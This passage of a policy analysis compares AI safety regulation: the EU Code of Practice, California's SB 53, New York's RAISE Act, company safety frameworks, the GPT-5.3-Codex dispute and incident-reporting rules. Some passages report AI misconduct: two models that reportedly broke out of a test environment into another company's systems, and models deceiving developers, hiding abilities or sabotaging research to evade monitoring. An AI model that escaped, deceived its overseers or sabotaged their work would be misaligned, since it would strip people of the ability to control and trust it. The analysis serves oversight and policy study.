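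| Code of practice | Months to a few years | Experts or officials write it after consultation | Indirect, as a guide to what the law requires |
| Technical standard | Often years | Specialist committees write it, often with many members from industry | Weak unless a law refers to it |
| Company plan | Days, if managers agree | None | Only if a law makes the company follow it |

Moving detail down the table generally makes it easier to change, because fewer people have to agree. For the same reason, the people a requirement is meant to protect have less say in it. Technical standards are an exception, since they can be slow to write even though voters have little say in them. According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), the Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, depending on when the supporting standards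 would be ready. Legislators adopted a version of the delay, which took effect in July 2026 and moved the duties to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Text written for one layer of requirements can be reused in another. The UK government wrote its voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) partly as a basis for a global technical standard at ETSI, a European standards body. This lets a government try out a requirement before companies come under pressure to follow it everywhere.

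California relies mostly on its statute and each company's own safety framework. A company must describe how it takes account of national and international standards, but it doesn't have to adopt any particular one. In Europe, Commission guidelines, the Code of Practice and company frameworks add detail to the AI Act, and technical standards should eventually do the same. This gives officials more places to correct a mistake, but developers have to read more documents to find out what they must do.

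The AI Act shows how slow legislation can be. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began a year later. The Commission could enforce those duties and fine developers only from August 2026, more than five years after the proposal.

Over the same period companies replaced their models several times. In July 2025 the Code's drafters named OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models. Only o3 was also among Bommasani and colleagues' examples for March, and OpenAI released its successor, GPT-5, five days after the duties took effect. The European Commission gives developers until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. That includes all three of the July examples, but few people may still be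 using them by then.

Legislators can change statutes quickly when they agree. The EU passed its delay to the rules for high-risk systems in about eight months, and New York amended the RAISE Act three months after the governor signed it. But nobody can plan a safety regime on the assumption that legislators will agree.

### Who wrote the Code of Practice

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks but doesn't explain how, so the Code of Practice does. In July 2024 the AI Office invited interested parties to take part in drafting it, and it then appointed independent experts to lead four working groups, according to the European Commission. Participants could comment in meetings or in writing. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) reports that 13 experts wrote the text with input from more than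 1,000 contributors, including developers, academics and civil society groups.

The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025 (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #26*, 2025). The final version appeared on 10 July 2025, about two months after the Act's deadline and three weeks before the duties began.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI became less detailed during drafting. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) had 16 commitments on systemic risk, and the final version has ten. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss' guide, *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, the drafters cut detail on what a risk framework should contain and relied more on general principles. The firm suggests that the Commission may hope that companies will reach a consensus on the rest, and sees a lack of clarity until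 they do.

Developers had more influence on the drafts than most other contributors because the drafters held separate workshops for them. No elected body voted on the wording, although it now guides how officials apply an Act passed by Parliament and the Council.

### What the Code requires

Two of the Code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to every developer of general-purpose models. Under the transparency chapter, the developer fills in a standard form about the model, keeps it up to date for the AI Office and gives the relevant parts to companies that build products on the model, normally within 14 days of a request. Under the copyright chapter, the developer adopts a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting publishers' and artists' decisions to reserve their rights against data mining.

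The safety and security chapter is by far the longest and applies only to models with systemic risk. The developer starts by writing a safety framework. For each model, it then looks for systemic risks and must always consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. It works out scenarios for each risk, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.

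Next, the developer decides whether the risks are acceptable. It usually does this with tiers, which are measurable levels of dangerous capability, and it must define at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. It also has to leave a safety margin in case its tests understate what the model can do or its safeguards fail. If the risks are unacceptable, it may not go ahead with development, release or use until it has reduced them and repeated the assessment.

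Before releasing the model, the developer sends the AI Office a report that explains why the risks are acceptable and what conditions would change that judgment. The developer also commits to guarding against theft, assigning clear responsibilities within the company, reporting serious incidents, and keeping records. Some terms are simpler for smaller companies.

The chapter is management-based regulation with some precise rules. A developer must give the AI Office its framework within five business days of approving it, and normally update the report on each of its most capable models every six months. A developer that the AI Office thinks is acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim one at once. An official can check these dates without knowing much about AI. But the developer writes its own criteria for "acceptable" risk. The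 AI Office could find the justification for them unconvincing, but the Code sets no maximum probability of disaster to compare the developer's estimate with.

### What signing does

Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. Meta didn't sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so xAI has to show in some other way that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

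The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Companies that sign can expect less paperwork and more certainty. Christoph explains that the Commission will focus on whether signatories keep to the Code, while companies that haven't signed can expect more requests for information and will have to supply more detail.

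Under the Act, only European harmonised standards give companies that follow them a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume they comply with the Act. The EU's standards bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request, and developers can rely on a code of practice until the standards exist. Future of Life Institute correctly says that codes of practice don't give this presumption, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, writes that signatories to the Code do get it. The Code's introduction, which Zacherl (2025) reproduces in *Code of Practice*, also warns that adherence isn't "conclusive evidence of compliance".

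The Commission could still find that a company that followed the Code had broken the Act. Breaking a commitment in the Code isn't an offence in itself, so the Commission would have to show a breach of the Act to fine a signatory. But a company that had ignored its own commitments would find it hard to argue that it had met the Act's duties by other means.

The AI Office and developers will work out much of what the Code means in private. The European Commission says its first choice for assessing compliance is technical compliance dialogues, in which AI Office staff discuss a developer's practices with the developer. The signatories have also set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the Code consistently. Such talks can settle what "appropriate" means for a new kind of model in weeks, well before a court would hear the case. But outsiders can't easily tell whether the AI Office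 has explained a requirement or weakened it, or whether it has told two rivals the same thing.

### Keeping requirements current

The simplest way to keep requirements up to date is to set a review date. According to the European Commission, the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and may issue guidance or arrange formal updates in between. If training compute doubles every six months, the rate Ansari cites, the largest training runs will use 16 times as much compute after two years. The drafters also proposed a regular cycle of about two years, because developers need to be able to plan, but they wanted emergency updates that could take effect immediately in rare cases. *From Code to Compliance*, by the European think tank interface, lists an updating mechanism among the things the Code needs to succeed.

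A review is of little use unless someone has noticed what needs to change. The drafters complained that AI Office staff were so busy with urgent deadlines that following frontier developments was "nobody's job", and recommended a separate foresight unit. Signatories must reassess their own frameworks more often, every 12 months or sooner if a serious incident or a change in their methods suggests that the framework no longer works.

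Legislators can also delegate the power to change parts of a law. The AI Act lets the Commission alter the 10^25 FLOP threshold through a delegated act, a binding rule that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object, normally within three months. Mondaq's *Another EU AI Act Milestone* notes that the Commission may also amend the technical criteria for identifying the most capable models. The Code's drafters urged the Commission to use such powers, warning that hundreds of models could exceed the threshold within a few years. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend changes to SB 53's definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them.

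Bommasani and colleagues recommend that lawmakers be able to replace a metric as well as change its threshold. There is a good argument for delegating more than the power to adjust one number, since a higher compute threshold wouldn't help if compute stopped tracking danger. But the broader the power, the more officials are making law themselves.

An expiry clause ends a requirement on a set date unless lawmakers renew it, so outdated rules lapse without a repeal. But opponents of a useful rule need only block its renewal, and a developer that expects a duty to lapse next year may delay spending on compliance. The AI Act applies a weaker version to the Commission's delegated powers, which last five years from August 2024 and renew automatically unless Parliament or the member states' governments object.

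A developer's duties under the Code grow as methods improve, without any amendment, because the Code requires a "state-of-the-art" framework and tests that are at least state of the art. It defines "best practice" as the methods developers accept as the best at a given time, and "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology that goes beyond best practice. A developer that relies on either term must keep a record of its reasons and show it to the AI Office on request.

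This wording is attractive in a fast-moving field, but it works only if somebody can identify the forefront. If experts disagree about which test is best, the company will choose the one that suits it. Best practice could also get worse. If the leading companies all dropped an expensive safeguard, it would be hard to argue that they still accepted it as best. A company that invents a costly safeguard may raise the standard for itself and its rivals, so whether it publishes the safeguard could depend on who can afford it. The best available method may also be poor, so a developer could use the most advanced test for deception and still miss a deceptive model.

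The Code also adjusts some duties by comparing models. A developer needn't meet the security commitment for a model that is less capable than some model anyone can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. The exemption expands automatically as open-weight models improve. But it depends on capability alone, so if someone published the parameters of a very dangerous model, developers would immediately no longer have to secure any weaker model.

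### Licensed private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argue that governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI and should create a market for regulation instead. The government would decide what results it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private companies or nonprofits as regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to hire one of these regulators, which would write the detailed requirements, inspect the developer and penalise violations. The government would supervise the regulators and could withdraw their licences.

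Private regulators could pay technical experts competitive salaries and change a requirement within days. Competition would reward a regulator that found a cheaper way to achieve the same safety, and a single regulator could serve a developer in several countries. Their role would be much larger than that of the auditors in the Illinois law, who will check compliance but won't write the requirements.

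One objection is that developers would choose the most lenient regulator. The regulators would depend on developers' fees, much as credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis depended on fees from the banks whose securities they rated. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by checking results and withdrawing licences from regulators that fail.

That reply works when results are quick to measure, but for catastrophic risks they aren't. Suppose a strict regulator and a lenient one each have five clients, and each client's chance of a major accident per year is 0.5 per cent under the strict regulator and 2 per cent under the lenient one. The strict regulator has a 93 per cent chance of getting through three years without an accident (0.995^15). The lenient one has a 74 per cent chance (0.98^15), although its clients are four times as likely to have one. The government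 would usually see two clean records and have no grounds for withdrawing either licence.

The government could monitor near misses and test results instead of waiting for disasters, but it would then need much of the expertise that the scheme was supposed to supply. It could also assign regulators to developers at random and pay them from a common levy, so that regulators could not win customers by being lenient. But developers could then no longer choose their regulator, which would remove most of the competition that Hadfield and Clark expect to make private regulators better than public ones.

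## Company safety frameworks as binding rules

California already leaves much of its AI rule-writing to private parties, without licensing anyone. Under SB 53, each large frontier developer writes the detailed rules it must follow. These safety frameworks used to be voluntary, but since January 2026 the attorney general has been able to sue a company that breaks its own framework.

### How a promise becomes a duty

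The statute, in AGORA's copy, obliges a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten topics:

- using national and international standards and industry best practice
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities
- applying safeguards when a model reaches them
- reviewing the safeguards before release or extensive internal use
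- using outside assessors
- revising the framework
- protecting unreleased model weights
- responding to safety incidents
- making sure that staff carry all this out
- managing risks from internal use

A company's framework would be defective if it omitted one of these topics. But the statute sets no capability threshold, minimum safeguard or maximum level of risk, and no official has to approve the framework before the company starts using it.

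The company also may not make materially false or misleading statements about how it follows its framework. It has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances. This defence covers only statements, so a company that failed to follow its framework because it sincerely misread it could still face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

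With each new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, the role of any outside evaluators and the other steps it took under the framework. It may black out trade secrets and security details, but it must generally describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. Outsiders can therefore compare what a company promised with what it says it did.

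The company must review its framework at least once a year and can amend it at any time. If a change is material, the company has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The statute doesn't require the justification to be a good one, and it allows changes that weaken the framework. A company could drop a safeguard, release a model without it the next day and publish its reasons at the end of the 30 days. The statute doesn't make clear whether the old version still binds the company in the meantime.

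The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) calls this "a very light-touch approach". The legislature chose it because, according to its findings, the major developers had already made frameworks an industry practice, but not all of them reported enough, or consistently enough, to protect the public.

### From risk category to decision-maker

In most frameworks, the company names a category of risk and defines a level of capability at which the risk becomes serious. It then sets safeguards for that level and says who decides whether they are good enough.

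OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and has two levels, High and Critical. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Under the framework, OpenAI won't release a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews separate reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards, then advises the company's leaders, who make the decision.

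A company can make any part of this structure precise or leave it vague. In August 2025 xAI committed not to deploy a model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an essay for the watchdog group the Midas Project, Gallagher responds that loss of control is arguably a bigger danger in a model that acts on its own than in a chatbot. Because xAI had published a number, anyone could see the conflict, and the company could only dispute which models the limit covered.

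Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 the company updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for difficult problems. The updated mode scored 84.6 per cent on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, against 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google said that Deep Think ran on the older model and that the existing evaluations applied. It later added that it had done further safety evaluations. A week after the update it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think users had already been using an unannounced new model. She may be right, but outsiders couldn't check, and the word "material" set no numerical threshold they could hold Google to.

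### What twelve frameworks promise

The most detailed comparison of these documents is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. It scores the frameworks of 12 companies that had promised at the Seoul summit to write one. Six other companies that had made the promise, including Mistral AI, had not published one.

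The researchers scored the frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria were grouped into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance, meaning who decides and who checks. A framework got 0 per cent on a criterion it didn't mention, 50 per cent for moderate coverage with important gaps and 100 per cent for exemplary coverage. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than a commitment such as "we will". One researcher scored three of the areas, another scored governance, and two more reviewed all 780 scores.

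Anthropic scored highest of the 12 companies, with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33. The median was 18 per cent, and Cohere scored lowest with 8. A company that copied the best provision any of the 12 had published on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent overall. It would have scored 75 per cent on governance, against a median of 20. Banks and nuclear plants have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades, so AI companies could adopt these existing practices. The combined best provisions would have scored only 39 per cent on risk analysis, possibly because nobody yet has good methods.

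Some promises were specific enough for an outsider to check. Naver, a South Korean company, promised to test its models every three months or whenever performance rose sixfold. Ten of the 12 companies scored at least 50 per cent for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. But on the hardest decisions, such as pausing development, most used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". They often promised to develop safeguards later instead of naming them. The median score for safeguards against loss of control was 6 per cent, and no company reached 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept.

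Two companies revised their frameworks while the researchers were working, and both made some of their promises weaker.

| Company and subject | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, telling law enforcement | Would notify "immediately" | "May notify" |
| xAI, outside testing of safeguards | Committed to it | No commitment left |
| Google DeepMind, threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Acceleration of, for example, twice the 2020–2024 rate | Acceleration compared with "historical rates" |
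| Google DeepMind, updating the safety case | "Will be updated" | "May be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Google DeepMind, who reviews | Three named councils | "Appropriate governance function" |

Neither company gave clear reasons for these changes. They may have found the earlier wording impractical, or they may have changed only what they tell the public. Stelling and colleagues object that nobody outside the companies can tell which. If SB 53 had been in force, the companies would have had to publish a justification for any of these changes that were material.

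The scores measure what companies have written down, and are a poor guide to how safe the companies are. A careless company that promises a great deal can outscore a careful one with a short framework. xAI got credit for promising in its framework to share evaluation results, but released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model. Meta scored 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20, but AI Lab Watch, another rating project that looked at wider evidence, gave Meta 5 per cent and Google DeepMind 20. Scorers could also reasonably disagree about whether a passage deserved 25 or 50 per cent.

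The criteria are deliberately demanding, and they come from a paper that three of the study's six authors helped write. SaferAI also advised G42, an Emirati company, on its framework, which came third. The authors disclose this and publish the reasons for every score, so readers can check them. Other research also supports the low marks. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) used a different method to assess one of the two highest-scoring frameworks and reached the conclusion in its title.

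In February 2026 Anthropic released version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which was the first of these voluntary frameworks, and dropped its promise to pause on its own if it couldn't make a model safe enough. Unlike xAI and Google DeepMind, Anthropic explained its reasons at length. Although the explanation doesn't restore the promise, it addresses the study's criticism of unexplained changes.

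### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced it as the company's first model to reach High for cybersecurity.

OpenAI rated the model High as a precaution. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the report published with the model, staff had tested it on professional hacking puzzles, flaws in real web applications and attacks against a simulated network. It was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three. But the tests were limited, since the simulated network had no defenders who might notice an intruder, so OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was High and couldn't rule it out either.

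Under the framework, a High rating in cybersecurity brings several safeguards. One set deals with misalignment, in which a model works against its developer's intentions, for instance by hiding its abilities or sabotaging research. These safeguards apply when the company uses the model internally on a large scale. The Midas Project believed the rating alone triggered them, and said OpenAI had released the model without them. If so, OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore the law. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported the accusation five days after the release.

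OpenAI did monitor how its staff used the model, but only after the fact. In the system card, OpenAI concedes that this monitoring wouldn't be adequate for a formal report on the safeguards for internal use. It argued in a note that it didn't need those safeguards yet, because it had meant to require them only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. There is some sense in this, since a model that can break into computers but soon loses track of its plan is less likely to escape or sabotage research successfully.

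OpenAI was explaining what it had meant, but outsiders had only the published text to rely on. It admitted that the wording was ambiguous and could suggest that every internal deployment of a High model needed the safeguards. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the text didn't look ambiguous to him. OpenAI's admission favours the Midas Project, because it shows that the stricter reading was at least a natural one. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release.

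Even on OpenAI's reading, someone had to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy, and OpenAI had no robust test or threshold for that. It relied on proxies, such as the public benchmark TerminalBench, and on the judgment of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project objected that these couldn't prove the ability was absent, and that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for autonomous work. The system card also reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found the model still making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis. This doesn't show that the model could pursue a secret plan alone for days, but it casts some doubt on OpenAI's conclusion.

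OpenAI couldn't rule out that the model had High cyber capability, so it assumed the model did. It also couldn't measure long-range autonomy properly, but concluded that the model didn't have it. SB 53 doesn't tell companies which way to resolve such doubts.

OpenAI could have avoided most of the argument by writing a better sentence. Each of the following invented versions would begin "We will put misalignment safeguards in place before large-scale internal use of".

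| Rest of the sentence | Did GPT-5.3-Codex need the safeguards? | Still open to dispute |
|---|---|---|
| "any model rated High in cybersecurity, whatever its other abilities." | Yes | What counts as large-scale use or an adequate safeguard |
| "any model rated High in cybersecurity that also has long-range autonomy." | Unclear | Whether the model has it |
| "any model rated High in cybersecurity, unless it fails at least half of a named set of eight-hour tasks." | Yes, unless OpenAI ran the test and the model failed it | Whether the test is a good one, and the points in the first row |

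The second row gives the wording OpenAI said it had meant, which would have settled only the argument about interpretation. The third row keeps OpenAI's narrower policy but specifies a test and counts any doubt against the company.

OpenAI told Fortune it was confident that it had complied with SB 53. If its reading was reasonable, the good-faith defence would probably protect that statement, but it wouldn't excuse a failure to apply safeguards that the framework required. If the note in the system card was a material change rather than a clarification, it would also have started the 30-day period for publishing a new version of the framework. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

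The argument returned in a more serious form in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. The models had reportedly worked on their own for days, so OpenAI could hardly claim again that they lacked long-range autonomy. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already crossed its own red lines*, Nolan (2026) reported that several experts thought the models had reached the Critical level. OpenAI had promised to halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

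A model can qualify as Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of this criterion covered the incident, but he conceded that the flaws the models used might not have been severe enough. OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's questions about the threshold and promised a technical report after its review.

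### The incentive to promise little

Suppose the law requires developers to follow their own safety frameworks, and two developers' models do badly on the same safety test. One developer has promised to stop training after such a result, while the other has written that it "may consider" stopping. If both continue, only the first has broken the law, although both had described how they approach the risk. Lawyers reviewing draft frameworks will therefore recommend the vaguer wording.

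Some companies now keep a separate document for legal compliance. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher describes the new framework as much thinner, with levels of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. SaferAI's researchers scored the Responsible Scaling Policy because it was more comprehensive, so the best result in their study belongs to a document that Anthropic didn't write to comply with California's law. OpenAI also has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which defines severe risk using SB 53's figures of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. This second document may be why Nolan treated OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as binding in February and called it voluntary in July.

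A company may have innocent reasons for keeping two documents, such as wanting a stable legal text while safety staff keep revising their own. SB 53 may also apply to the voluntary policy. It defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for handling catastrophic risk, and an attorney general could argue that the voluntary policy fits that definition. The law's ban on misleading statements also covers statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk in general, so a company that lied about following its voluntary policy could be liable.

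xAI and Google DeepMind made their weaker promises before Newsom signed SB 53, so the law can't be the only cause. Gallagher blames competition, which puts a company that slows down alone at a disadvantage. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, described a different problem when explaining why the company changed it. He said that if reaching a threshold means an expensive pause, the staff who run the tests come under "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the model hasn't reached it. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgments as a result. OpenAI's experts were in a similar position with GPT-5.3-Codex, because a finding of long-range autonomy would have required safeguards that the company didn't have. A firm promise can therefore distort the tests that trigger it, even if no one is ever fined.

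### The case for letting companies write the rules

The main defence of SB 53 is that nobody knows enough yet to write better rules. *Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi and co-authors, argues that the law's mix of trust and verification, which Bommasani and colleagues had proposed in 2025, is meant to produce the missing evidence. Dean Ball, who advised on *Trust but Verify*, has also argued that the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. *Trust but Verify* calls SB 53 "a critical first step" and says California still has choices to make, including how detailed frameworks should be.

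The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute gives this defence some support. A small watchdog group with no special access compared two public documents and found an apparent breach within days. The public also learned that one of the world's leading developers couldn't reliably measure how long its models could work alone, which a legislator drafting the next law would want to know. Five months later, two of those models apparently worked alone for days.

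But all of this depended on OpenAI writing a fairly specific framework and a candid system card. If the framework had been vaguer and the system card less candid, critics would have had nothing to compare. The incentive to promise little therefore undermines evidence-gathering as well as enforcement, and the defence works only as long as companies keep their frameworks specific.

California could keep company frameworks detailed without dictating their content. It could require each framework to name the test for each threshold, the safeguard that applies when the threshold is reached, the person who decides and what happens when the test is inconclusive. Naming a decision-maker should be easy, since most of the 12 frameworks already explain how the company decides. Naming a good test for long-range autonomy would be much harder, but a company without one would have to say so.

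Gallagher wants to go further and stop companies from writing their own standards. Her model is American accounting, where an expert nonprofit board writes the rules and a federal agency oversees the board. She argues that independent audits alone wouldn't be enough, because an auditor who checks a company against an undemanding framework will probably find that it complied. Ball's objection still has some force against her proposal, since accountants had generations of company failures to learn from before they settled on their rules, and an AI standards board would start with very few.

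## Published documents, incident reports and whistleblowers

A standards board or regulator can learn about an AI developer's failures from documents the developer publishes or files, from reports it submits after an incident, or from its employees. The developer writes the documents and reports itself, so its employees are often the only people who can contradict it.

### What developers publish and file

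The transparency report that California requires with each new or substantially modified model is short and takes little work. According to AGORA's copy of SB 53, it gives the company's website, a way to contact the company, and the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions. Only large frontier developers must also summarize their risk assessments. A company can put all of this in its system card, so one that already publishes thorough cards may have to change very little.

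New York copied these rules with a few changes. California requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic in its safety framework, while the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A single vague sentence on outside testing might meet California's requirement but not New York's.

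The EU's Code of Practice asks developers for much more in their Model Reports. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a developer describes how it trained the model, which principles the model should follow and which topics it should refuse. It also supplies the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user types anything. The report also covers the developer's plans for the model over the next six months and any reports from independent evaluators.

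The developer must report all test results that bear on systemic risk, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The samples may help an official tell whether a low score on a hacking test means that the model can't hack, that it refused to try, or that the test software kept crashing.

The EU and California also differ in who can read the documents. The AI Office gets the Model Report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. The developer must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to deal with systemic risks, and can leave out commercially sensitive information. California's reports are public, but SB 53 lets developers redact them to protect trade secrets and security, and no official checks the redactions in advance. Outside critics therefore have more information to examine in California,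 as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed, while scrutiny in Europe depends largely on whether the AI Office has enough staff to read what it receives.

All developers of general-purpose models in the EU, including those that release open-weight models, must also publish a summary of their training data. In a template from July 2025, the European Commission asks them to name the main public datasets, say whether they used licensed material, customers' data or synthetic data, and list the top 10 per cent of internet domains they scraped, measured by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies may list fewer domains. A novelist could learn from the list that a developer had scraped a website full of pirated books, but not whether hers was among them. California covers training data in a separate statute, AB 2013, rather than in SB 53.

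The standard form in the Code's transparency chapter records details such as the model's size, training compute and energy use. Developers may publish the completed form but don't have to.

The documents that deal with unreleased models are confidential. Developers send California's Office of Emergency Services quarterly summaries of risks from internal use, which the office must show only to staff who need them. SB 53 doesn't specify what a summary should contain. New York, unlike California, requires a developer to get the state's agreement before sending its summaries on a different schedule.

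Developers disclosed less in 2025 than the year before, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scores companies out of 100 on what they reveal about their models. The average fell from 58 to 40, though this overstates the change because the researchers had added new questions and secretive companies such as xAI. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies revealed least about training data, training compute and what happened once people were using their models. The index measures openness rather than safety, and IBM doesn't build the models that worry legislators most. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of a separate rating of AI companies, looks at whether they tell governments about serious incidents.

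### Which incidents developers must report, and when

Mandatory incident reports are new for this industry. In July 2025, only China and the EU required them for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The table adds the three American states. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the 72-hour rule for Illinois, and Davis Wright Tremaine describes the 24-hour rule.

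| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident, defined as in California | 72 hours from determining that one has occurred, or from learning enough to reasonably believe so | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
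| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general |
| All three states | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | In California and New York, a suitable authority such as the police |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
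| | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of model weights | 5 days | Same |
| | Death | 10 days | Same |
| | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days | Same |

Under the Code, the first report covers what happened, who was harmed, which model was involved and what the developer is doing about it. The developer then sends an update at least every four weeks and a final report, with an analysis of the causes, within 60 days of resolving the incident. Companies that haven't signed the safety chapter, such as Meta, aren't bound by these deadlines. The AI Act itself only requires them to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

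California's definition of a critical safety incident is much narrower than the phrase suggests. It covers four situations:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and a person dies or is injured.
- A catastrophic risk comes about, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from certain kinds of AI-related event.
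- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

California doesn't require a company to report the theft of its best model, even by a foreign intelligence service, until someone is hurt. A developer in the EU that has signed the Code has five days to report such a theft. California also doesn't require companies to report an autonomous cyberattack that costs hospitals $900 million but injures nobody.

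Apart from the deception clause, the definition also leaves out near misses, which the Code defines as situations in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. The Code doesn't require separate reports on these. A developer mentions patterns of near misses when they seem connected to a serious incident, and may have to revise its Model Report after a near miss. There is a reasonable case for limiting the duty, because models make mistakes constantly and an agency that received a report on each would soon stop reading them. But in a field with few disasters to study, near misses provide most of the evidence. Regular summaries of near misses, with full reports only for the most serious, would give officials that evidence without sending them more reports than they can read.

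### When the clock starts

Suppose a company's monitoring software records on 1 March that a model has copied confidential files from another firm. An engineer reads the record on 10 March and concludes that this probably happened, and on 20 March a committee confirms it. If the event were reportable under all of these rules, and posed no immediate danger to life, the deadlines would be:

| Rules | Start of the period | Report due |
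|---|---|---|
| California | 10 or 20 March, depending on what "discovering" means | 25 March or 4 April |
| New York and Illinois | 10 March, when the engineer has grounds for a reasonable belief | 13 March |
| EU Code, cybersecurity breach | Probably 10 March, when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement | 15 March |

Under California's wording, a company benefits if its committee takes its time. New York and Illinois avoid this problem, but in all four places the reporting deadline may never start to run for a company that never reads its own records. A lawyer could argue that the company learned the facts when its software stored them, though that stretches the ordinary meaning of "learn".

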